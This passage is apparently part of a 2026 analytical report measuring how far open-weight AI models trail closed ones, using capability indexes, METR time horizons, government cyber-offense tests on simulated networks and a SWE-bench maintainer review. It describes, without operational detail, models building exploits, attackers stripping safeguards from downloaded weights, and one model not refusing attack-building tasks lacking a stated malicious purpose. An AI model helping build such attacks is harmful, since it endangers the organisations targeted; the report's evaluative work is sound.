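| 4 November, when Moonshot released the weights | 64 | How long did people who need the weights have to wait for this level? |
| 3 December, when Raschka made the comparison | 93 | How old was the best open-weight model's level that day? |

The 64-day figure is best for comparing releases because the count stops at the same event for every model. The 93-day figure describes the gap on one date. It grows by one day each day until someone releases a stronger open-weight model, then drops.

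Small differences in score can change the lag a lot. Amazon Ergo scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached on 9 June. If Kimi K3.1 Pro had also scored 323, 14 points lower than it did, it would have been 148 days behind on 4 November instead of 64. The lag would grow by 84 days because the closed frontier stays flat for weeks and then jumps when a lab releases a new model. An error of a few points may therefore leave the lag unchanged, or it may move the starting date back to an earlier release.

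### Looking back and looking ahead

All three of Kimi's figures give the age of the closed model it matched. They don't estimate when an open-weight model will match today's best closed one, which is what people often want to know.

The two answers can differ even for the same release. Looking back from Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag was 64 days. Looking ahead from Fable 5, people who need open weights waited up to 148 days for a model at least as good, and the one they got was better. (The wait was shorter if another open-weight model passed 323 before Kimi did.)

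By 3 December, 24 days after the count began on 9 November, no open-weight model had matched Fable 5.2's score of 368. Raschka finds that several flagship open-weight models were roughly two to six months behind the frontier when they came out. If matching 368 takes a similar time, an open-weight model will do it between January and May 2027. This is only a rough guess, because Raschka's range describes how far behind models were at release, not how long it took for an open-weight model to match a particular frontier score.

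Forward lags are also hard to measure for recent models. In early December, for example, any completed wait for a level that closed models first reached in September would be about three months or shorter. Longer waits would still be running, so averaging only the completed ones would understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* avoids this bias by recording each gap under the date on which an open model caught up. This makes the latest figures comparable with earlier ones, but they can be used to answer only the backward question.

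Another way to look ahead is to draw a line through past lags and extend it. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) did this with the Intelligence Index about six months before that date. The lag had been shrinking since mid-2024, and the line reached zero on 3 December. Dborin doubted the result and repeated the analysis on 18 of Artificial Analysis's measures. The average lag across them had stayed just under five months throughout. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while most of the others had grown moderately. Raschka published his comparison on the day of the forecast, when the lag was 93 days.

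### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark that separates today's models is usually too hard for old ones, and old benchmarks are too easy for new models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), deals with this by estimating the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together. Its formula is close to the one CAISI uses, but it applies to a model's score on a whole benchmark:

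expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Two models can be compared even if they weren't tested on the same benchmarks. For example, a 2023 model and a 2026 model can be compared through models from 2024 and 2025 if each shares some benchmarks with them.

Epoch AI runs some of the tests itself and takes other scores from outside leaderboards, such as those for ARC-AGI-2 and DeepSWE. It also uses scores that developers reported for 14 benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU. It adjusts for guessing, so on a test with four options per question, a score of 25% counts as zero and 70% counts as 60%. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scales every other model's score to match.

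Epoch AI has used the ECI to estimate the general lag twice. In October 2025, it plotted the best closed and best open-weight scores over time and measured how much later the open-weight line reached the same scores. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI's headline gives the average as around three months. The lag varied a lot. In the summer of 2024, Llama 3.1 405B scored level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini. On Raschka's measure, the same Llama model was 71 days behind.

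In May 2026, Epoch AI identified the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May, then found the latest date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

That result depends heavily on the definition of "significantly better." Epoch AI randomly resampled the benchmark scores many times, recalculated the index for each sample, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the samples. When it instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose from four months to six. The 5% rule also makes the lag look shorter when the data are poorer, because a weaker model is more likely to reach 5% when the scores are less certain.

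The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models fell further behind. Four months is well within the first estimate's margin of error. The method also changed, and a daily average includes the wait for the next open-weight release. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was 64 days at release but averaged about 78 days between 4 November and 3 December.

### One model, three lags on the ECI

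Epoch AI's list of its work on open models has no general estimate of the lag newer than May, but its index data from 1 September are enough to calculate one. The highest-scoring open-weight model then was Kimi K3, at 157.3. Epoch AI dates the model to 16 July and has also fitted a trend line to the closed models that set records, so there are three ways to calculate the lag.

| Rule | Count starts | Lag on 16 July |
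|---|---|---|
| First closed model with at least the same score | 5 March 2026 (GPT-5.4 Pro, 158.6) | 133 days |
| Last day on which the closed leader was not significantly better | 22 April 2026 or later | 85 days or less |
| Day on which the trend line reached the same score | About 10 February 2026 | 156 days |

The second rule gives a much shorter lag than the first because GPT-5.4 Pro's 1.2-point lead over Kimi K3 is well within the margin of error. If the two models count as level, the lag is measured from the last day before a stronger closed model, GPT-5.5 Pro, took the lead. The published scores don't show whether Kimi K3 would also count as level with GPT-5.5 Pro. If it did, the lag would be even shorter.

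The trend line gives the longest lag. It rises by 14 points a year and runs through 13 record-setting models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The line smooths out the steps in the frontier, so the lag depends less on the exact day a lab released its model. But the line can also be above the score of every available model. On 10 February it had reached 157.3, while the best available closed model scored 156.2.

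The slope of the line also provides a check on Epoch AI's four-month estimate. In May the average gap between the best closed and open-weight models was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, closed models need about seven months to gain 8 points. That is much closer to the six months Epoch AI got without the 5% rule than to four, so six months is probably the better summary of the score gap in early 2026.

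By 1 September, the gap between Fable 5 and Kimi K3 had narrowed to about 5 points. When DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, the gap between the best closed and open-weight models was only 3 points. Between R1 and Kimi K3, the best open-weight score rose by about 12 points a year and the best closed score by about 13, so the smaller gap doesn't mean that open-weight models have been steadily catching up.

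This difference in speed also makes the forward lag differ from the backward lag. On their trend line, closed models took about 4.4 months to gain the last 5 points. Open-weight models would need about 5.2 months at their own pace. A growth rate estimated from two endpoints is unreliable, but the forward lag will be longer than the backward lag whenever open-weight models improve more slowly than closed ones.

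The gap in points between two models can also change without any change to the models. GPT-5.5 Pro led Kimi K2.6 by 7.8 points in the May data. The lead grew to 10.7 points in the September data because Epoch AI had added results and recalculated every score. Two ECI figures are only comparable if they come from the same edition of the index.

### Seventeen benchmarks, public and private

*How far behind are open models?* analyzes nine public and eight private benchmarks separately. For each benchmark, it sets a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and identifies the first closed model and the first open model to cross each threshold. The time between the two crossings is one data point, and there are about 110 in total.

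Open models were roughly four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Both lags were shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and have grown since, which matches the widening ECI gap. The two groups share no benchmarks, so the similar trends are some evidence that the growth is real. Including only Chinese open models gives nearly the same results from July 2024 on.

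For each new open model, the study counts every threshold that no earlier open model had crossed, including the low ones. A commenter asked how Kimi K2.5 could be ten months behind on ARC-AGI-2 when Grok 4, the oldest model the commenter listed as beating it, had come out less than seven months before Kimi K2.5. The researchers replied that the model itself was less than ten months behind, but that one of the gaps it closed had lasted that long.

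If DeepSeek V4 Pro had scored about 40% on the official version of ARC-AGI-2, averaging over thresholds would have included a gap of five months for the level that several closed models reached in November 2025, and another of eight or nine months for a lower level that Grok 4 or GPT-5 Pro had reached earlier. Raschka's method would count only the five months. Averaging over thresholds therefore tends to give a longer lag than using a model's final score, especially on tests where open models improve in big jumps.

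Few benchmarks test every important model, which is a problem for any method that depends on which model came first. The researchers rejected a threshold if a missing model would probably have changed the gap significantly. They counted each pair of models only once per benchmark. Claude Opus 4.7 made the initial decisions, and the researchers overruled some of them, always to restore a data point. They published the data, the code and the reasons for each decision.

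Score quality is mixed among both the public and the private benchmarks. Six benchmarks have a single independent evaluator, and three of these are public (GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and a mock AIME) and three private (WeirdML, SimpleBench and METR's time horizons). Humanity's Last Exam has some of the weakest data, because the researchers had to add five open models by hand from public or self-reported scores. Every open-model crossing on that benchmark depends on those five models.

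Most of the known biases would make the lag on private benchmarks look longer than it is. Closed labs may have gained from their access to ARC-AGI and FrontierMath questions, and outside hosts may have run some open models badly. Evaluators also usually test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to cross a threshold early by luck.

The lag on public tests has the opposite problem, because training on public questions or close imitations of them makes open models seem to catch up sooner. The true lag on unfamiliar tasks may well be between the two estimates. Secrecy alone can't explain the difference between them, because the public and private tests also cover different subjects. Open models were furthest behind on the three reasoning tests, all of which were private.

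### Lag in time horizons

The evaluation group METR measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can do. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains the calculation. Researchers record how long skilled people take to complete each task and estimate how a model's chance of success falls as that time increases. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

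Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found that open models reached a given time horizon about 4.4 months after closed ones. It estimated that closed models' horizons were doubling every 5.5 months. At that rate, a 4.4-month lag means that closed models' horizon was 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as open models' at any given moment.

Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction. Success falls gradually as tasks get longer, so a model with a 12-hour horizon still fails some 8-hour tasks and completes some 16-hour ones. Mozilla's conclusion that both kinds of model can do tasks under eight hours and neither can do tasks over twelve is therefore too clear-cut.

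In the same fit, open models' horizons doubled every 3.9 months, faster than those of closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Dborin's trend line failed, which is a reason not to count on that, and the data on open models may be thin. According to a comment on *How far behind are open models?*, the last Chinese model METR had evaluated was a version of Kimi K2 from November 2025. Its horizon was 58 minutes, about the same as that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had come out more than eight months earlier.

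### Why the estimates differ

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) covers the 23 open-weight models that had set a new open record on the Intelligence Index by mid-June. Their lags ranged from 2.2 to 9.8 months, and the newest record-holder, GLM-5.2, was 3.4 months behind.

| Source | Date | Method | Benchmarks | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Average distance between the two frontiers, near-ties count as caught up | ECI | 3.5 |
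| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Daily average, near-ties count as caught up | ECI | 4 (6 without near-ties) |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Every threshold crossed | 9 public | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | Every threshold crossed | 8 private | 8–10 |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | First closed model to match GLM-5.2's score | Intelligence Index | 3.4 |
| Dborin | Mid-2026 | Average of separate lags | 18 Artificial Analysis measures | Just under 5 |
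| Mozilla | September 2026 | Trends fitted to task lengths | METR's tasks | 4.4 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | First closed model to match Kimi K3.1 Pro's score | Progress Index | 2.1 at release, 3.1 on 3 December |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods. Raschka's figures describe one strong release in late 2026, while Epoch AI's first estimate averages over almost three years. The results also depend on the rules for near-ties and thresholds, and on whether the lag is measured at release or as a daily average.

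The choice of tests can matter even more. By yaroslavvb's count, DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind, because its Intelligence Index score matched that of Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the September ECI, GPT-5 was the first closed model to reach V4 Pro's score, which makes the lag 8.5 months. Both figures use the same rule, so the difference must come from the tests. CAISI's estimate of eight months for the same model is therefore less of an outlier than it seems next to the other general estimates. The two indexes differ less on GLM-5.2, which was 3.4 months behind on the Intelligence Index and 6.9 on the ECI.

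Lags in individual fields also vary. In September 2026 Epoch AI found open-weight models about seven months behind on a visual test of furniture assembly, and Barry found a similar lag in cybersecurity.

The lag between countries is a separate measure from these figures. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. That comparison includes closed Chinese models and leaves out American open-weight ones such as Llama. All of these estimates leave out models that the labs have not released.

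In late 2026, the best open-weight model was roughly two to three months behind the frontier on a broad index. A gap of four to six months is more typical of the past year, and eight months or more is plausible on unfamiliar work.

### The same lag, a bigger difference

The difference in what models can do can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. If time horizons double every D months, a model L months behind the frontier has a horizon shorter by a factor of 2^(L/D).

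METR (2026) reports that horizons in its original data doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months by November 2026.

| Lag | Ratio of task lengths, doubling every 7 months | Ratio of task lengths, doubling every 3.6 months |
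|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 8 months | 2.2 | 4.7 |

Because the doubling time is now shorter, a four-month lag represents about as large a gap as an eight-month lag did before. To keep the ratio at 1.5, open-weight developers would have had to cut their lag from four months to about two. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag at release was about that short, at 64 days.

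The difference in hours has grown much more. In March 2025 the best time horizon was about an hour, so at the old pace a model four months behind had a horizon of about 40 minutes. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, and a model four months behind would reach about 12.5 hours. The leading model would usually finish many day-long jobs that the trailing model usually wouldn't.

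The ratios are more reliable than the hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would put the ratio for a four-month lag between 2.0 and 2.4. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62. Such an error would mostly cancel out in a ratio between two models, because it would affect both. The analysis couldn't rule out that METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time too.

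The ECI provides a rough check. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, the average gap of 8 points in early 2026 meant that closed models could handle tasks about three times as long as open-weight models could. A four-month lag would imply a ratio of 2.2 and a six-month lag a ratio of 3.2, so this result is another reason to prefer Epoch AI's stricter estimate.

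These ratios apply mainly to software tasks whose answers a program can check. METR's November update also included tasks that depend more on judgement, and even the leading models did poorly on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A lag in months means little for such work yet, because no closed model has reached a useful level for an open-weight one to match.

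## Measuring the lag in one field: offensive cyber skills

In July 2026, Kimi K3 ranked second among all models on AA-Briefcase, the private test of office work. That month, British and American government testers found it far behind the leading closed models at offensive cybersecurity. An overall estimate of the lag averages out such differences, so it can mislead anyone interested in a single field. Governments have paid particular attention to cyber skills because attackers can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards.

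The same pattern appeared before Kimi K3. In CAISI's 2025 tests, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 89.3 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, while GPT-5 scored 89.8. On the hacking benchmark Cybench, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40.0 and GPT-5 scored 73.5. Saturation explains some of the contrast, since neither model had much room to improve on MMLU-Pro. But the gap also varied between cyber benchmarks, at 33.5 points on Cybench and 15 on CVE-Bench.

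### Seventy short tasks and one long one

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published its first estimate of the cyber lag in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with older closed models on short tasks and a long simulated attack.

Each of the 70 short tasks tests a specific skill. AISI rates 18 of them as suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with ten or more years in the field. Every model got five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

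The long test is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish without help. "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model got ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and AISI recorded how many steps it completed.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On the range, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and more than seven months behind on the range, where it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier. AISI's internal tests had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

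The short-task result is fairly robust. AISI repeated the test with its full set of 96 tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens per task, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones. GLM-5.2 also kept up with Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels, though the expert level has only eight tasks, so each one is worth 12.5 points.

### Why the long test shows a longer lag

An obvious explanation is that small weaknesses compound over a long task. Suppose a task takes 32 consecutive steps, and one model completes each step 97% of the time and another 94%. The first finishes 38% of its runs and the second 14%, so a gap of 3 points per step becomes a gap of 24 points over the whole task.

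This explains a larger gap in scores, but not a longer lag in months. If success on the range depended only on the skills in the short tasks, GLM-5.2 would match Opus 4.6 there too, because both models' weaknesses would add up in the same way. It didn't, so either the range also requires something else, such as planning or recovering from mistakes, or the difference is partly luck.

GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, followed Opus 4.6's path to step 11, and then stalled. When a model can't complete one step in a chain, it can't show whether it could do the later ones, whereas failing one of a set of separate tasks doesn't affect the rest. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a particular cyber skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

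The scale is also coarse. GLM-5.2 fell short of Opus 4.6, and the next comparison model, Opus 4.5, is about three months older. A single difficult step could therefore account for most of the difference between four months and seven. AISI saw broadly similar results on its other ranges, but it has far fewer ranges than short tasks and treats the ranges as weaker evidence.

AISI also did no special tuning for the open-weight models, so it probably underestimates them slightly. People who download the weights can adapt a model to a particular kind of work, and nobody has published an estimate of the lag for models adapted this way.

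Models given the same token limit also differ widely in price. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Someone with $85 could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times. Repeated runs help if a model fails by chance, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

### Kimi K3 in the joint UK–US test

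AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and published the results on 23 July, a week after the model's launch. Besides The Last Ones, they used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 tasks. It gives a model a known flaw in the software Chrome uses to run web pages' code, and measures how serious an attack the model can build from it. The table's figures come from CAISI (2026), except the ExploitBench scores for Kimi K3 and the US models, which are the more exact ones reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

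| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks with the most serious outcome | none given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| The Last Ones, average step reached | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench because the benchmark gives partial credit, but it never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice. The US models did so in about half of the tasks. For a defender, that gap probably matters more than the difference in overall scores. Distillation may partly explain it, as The Decoder suggests, because Anthropic blocks answers about advanced attacks, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few of them.

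The size of the gap depends on which closed models are in the comparison. The testers didn't name the US models behind the 76.2% average. Two weeks earlier, in its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI reported ExploitBench scores of 57% for Anthropic's restricted model Mythos Preview, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Claude Opus 4.8. Kimi K3 would have been only 9 points behind GPT-5.5 and 6 behind Claude Opus 4.8. The tests may have differed slightly, since GLM-5.2 scored 21% in the earlier report and 24% in the later one, but the average is probably high mostly because it includes stronger models.

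On the range, Kimi K3 looks closer to the frontier when judged by whether it can complete the whole attack. No model had done so until April, when Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Kimi K3 succeeded in 1 of 10 about three months later. Ten runs are too few to distinguish 1 success from 2 or 3. But Kimi K3's other nine runs averaged only about 15 steps, and by July the best closed models were finishing 6 or 7 runs in 10.

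This test was preliminary. Kimi K3's hosting arrangements limited what the institutes could run, so CAISI's estimate of the model's overall cyber ability comes from ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error. The testers also turned off the US models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. With those safeguards on, the US models would often refuse a member of the public who asked for help building an attack, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying any of the tasks. The practical gap for an attacker was therefore smaller than the measured one.

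### Is the cyber lag longer than the overall lag?

CAISI and Epoch AI have each estimated how far open-weight models lag in cyber skills and overall, and they disagree about which lag is longer. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's cyber skills were similar to those of Opus 4.6, from four months earlier, while its overall level matched a model from six months earlier. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the overall lag averaged four months, and in October it estimated a cyber lag of six to seven months.

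Epoch AI measured the lag with a cyber version of its capabilities index, which combines about fifteen benchmarks that mostly test how well a model can build attacks from software flaws. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between two closed models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores are based on only a few tests.

The difference between Epoch AI's two estimates may be due more to how they were calculated than to anything specific to cybersecurity. Without the rule that counts near-ties as catching up, Epoch AI's estimate of the overall lag was six months, almost the same as its estimate of the cyber lag. Epoch AI also measured the cyber lag back from October, so that estimate includes the time between GLM-5.3's release and October.

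CAISI's cyber estimate also combines conflicting results. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, its set of 285 hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 70%, Mythos Preview 66% and GLM-5.2 39%. On ExploitBench, however, Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by 16 points. If the leading models change order from one cyber test to the next, a lag for the whole field can mislead in the same way as an overall lag.

| Tester | Open-weight model | Test | Cyber lag in months |
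|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal | Several, January–September 2025 | Similar to the July 2026 tests | 6–10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Nearly 7 |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short tasks | 5 |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | The Last Ones | More than 7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Several cyber benchmarks | 4 |
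| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | About fifteen cyber benchmarks | 6–7 |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | New ranges | About 5 |

The 2026 figures fit a lag of roughly four to seven months, but they come from only four open-weight models. That is enough to show fairly clearly that the lag is shorter than in most of 2025, but not enough to show whether it grew or shrank during 2026.

### A steady lag and a steep rise

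AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, concludes that the gap has "broadly held" since July while the cyber skills of freely available models have increased. If the lag is always six months, the best open-weight model in December can do what the best closed model could do in June, so any jump that closed models made in the first half of the year reaches everyone in the second half.

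Such a jump came in the spring of 2026. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in cyber skills. An open-weight developer that was five months behind and stayed on the old trend would have needed about a year to match it. In July, AISI warned that its results didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump. By the autumn, Kimi K3.1 Pro had done so, at least on AISI's ranges. It matched Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June.

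The new ranges have better defences than The Last Ones. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small corporate network called Doing Life in 3 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for Mythos 5. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. In June, the best open-weight model got only about a third of the way through a weakly defended network.

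Ten attempts per model can support only a loose sense of "comparable", because a model that succeeds twice could have a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. AISI put the cost of each successful attack at about $42. If that figure excludes failed runs, and failed runs cost about the same, three successes in ten attempts would bring the real cost to about $140 per success.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that both models worked in the same agent set-up. AISI disabled Mythos 5's safeguards and ran Kimi as released, through Moonshot's API, and Kimi refused nothing. Moonshot had said it cut the model's hacking skills before releasing the weights. If the API version did not have the same cuts, the downloadable model could be weaker than the one AISI tested.

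Meanwhile, closed models had improved. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network with no planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had switched off the safeguards, and the test was misconfigured, but a change from no successes to nearly perfect results within one developer's models is too large to be luck.

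GPT-6 Astra was out by late October. As a rough projection, an open-weight model will be able to do the same by about May 2027 if the lag stays between four and seven months. Martin quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as similarly expecting open-weight models to reach today's closed frontier in 2027.

None of these ranges has people defending it. The Last Ones also has a planted attack path and no penalty for setting off alarms. Success there shows that a model can attack a small, weakly protected network once it is inside. AISI cautions that success on even the newer ranges doesn't necessarily show that a model could get through a well-defended network. These simplifications limit what the results show about actual danger, but they affect the measured lag less, because open-weight and closed models face the same simplified network.

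### How much warning defenders get

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare by using a closed model to find and fix weaknesses. Based on the 2026 figures, they have about four to seven months.

Preparation time is most useful to people with access to the strongest closed models, and Anthropic restricts access to Mythos. Martin reports that in June the US government also ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using it. A British hospital or bank might therefore learn that a dangerous ability exists but be unable to use it to check its own systems.

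Other closed models can shorten defenders' head start. GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview's results within weeks, and Axios concluded that the time promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. This was less serious than a release of weights because OpenAI could still monitor and block GPT-5.5's users, but defenders had to rely on those safeguards working.

Software makers are using the time to fix vulnerabilities. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the head of the NCSC as saying that major suppliers now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in one month. But a fix protects only the organisations that install it. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports another NCSC official's warning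 that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

Even half a year may therefore be too short. After a wave of serious disclosures known as "Black October", Lambert predicted in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that the growth in discovered vulnerabilities would take a long time to level off. Open-weight models can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. A critic in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, but a hospital can't.

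### The scores that developers leave out

According to CAISI, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 without reporting any results on cyber benchmarks, safeguards, or resistance to attackers who try to take over the model's agents. Yet CAISI found that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber skills of any open-weight model at its release. Z.ai's own scores therefore left out the ability that worried governments most.

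The missing scores don't show whether Z.ai kept its results private or never ran such tests. A developer might reasonably not want to advertise how well its model attacks computers. But outsiders also need to know about the model's safeguards, and GLM-5.2's were uneven. It refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests, but never refused on ten tasks that asked it to build attacks without stating a malicious purpose.

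OpenAI, by contrast, rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber ability at launch, and AISI's tests supported the rating. Such a rating can also serve as marketing, but testers can check it, and it gives defenders a reason to act.

Government tests can fill the gap, though often too late to affect the release. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 came out 22 days after the model's weights, and AISI's comparison of Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 came out 34 days after Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights. Of the three government assessments, only the joint test of Kimi K3 appeared before the planned release of the weights, four days before. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of some closed frontier models, but The Next Web reports that it doesn't yet cover open ones.

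## Comparing benchmark scores with real work and actual use

AISI's simulated networks have no defenders, so an attack that succeeds there might fail against a real company. Benchmarks of ordinary work have a similar weakness, because they use automated graders whose standards may differ from those of a client or colleague. Researchers have measured the difference by asking professionals to judge models' work and by timing people who use AI. Records of which models people choose and pay for are separate evidence, since those choices depend on price and habit as well as quality.

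### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainer

SWE-bench Verified counts a task as solved if the model's change to the code passes automated tests. In an open-source project, a maintainer reads each proposed change, called a pull request or PR, and decides whether to merge it into the main version. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the two standards.

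METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The changes came from five closed models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR mixed in 47 of the original human-written changes and didn't tell the maintainers which were which.

The projects had merged all 47 human-written changes, but METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of them, which shows how strict and inconsistent reviewers are. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

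Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automated pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Before the adjustment, the five models passed the tests on 265 of 475 attempts, or 56%, and the maintainers would have merged about 21% of all attempts. So they accepted a little under 40% of the AI changes that had passed, compared with 68% of the human ones.

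Some of the rejected changes only had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the software or didn't fix the reported problem. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on almost the same number of tasks, 61 and 63, but GPT-5 did much worse on code quality. Two models with similar benchmark scores can therefore differ in how much of their work a maintainer would accept. METR tested no open-weight models, so its results can't show whether maintainers would reject more of DeepSeek's code than of Anthropic's.

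The benchmark understates the lag if maintainers reject more of the passing code from open-weight models than from closed ones, but the ranking and the lag stay the same if they reject about half of every model's passing code. There is a little evidence that open-weight models don't fare worse with maintainers. On FrontierCode 2.0, which grades code by whether a maintainer would accept it, the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored about the same as Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon.

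The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, and better prompts might have fixed many of the style problems. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. It also found signs that the gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate was widening by about 10 points a year, but this trend was no longer significant when the analysis included only record-setting models.

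Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write a pull request's tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject other working solutions. METR's maintainers looked at rejected changes for 27 tasks and found a valid change for only one task. OpenAI found far more flaws in SWE-bench Verified, but it had chosen tasks that o3 struggled with. A benchmark can thus underrate models on its hardest tasks and still overstate how much of their code people would merge.

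### Do developers work faster with AI?

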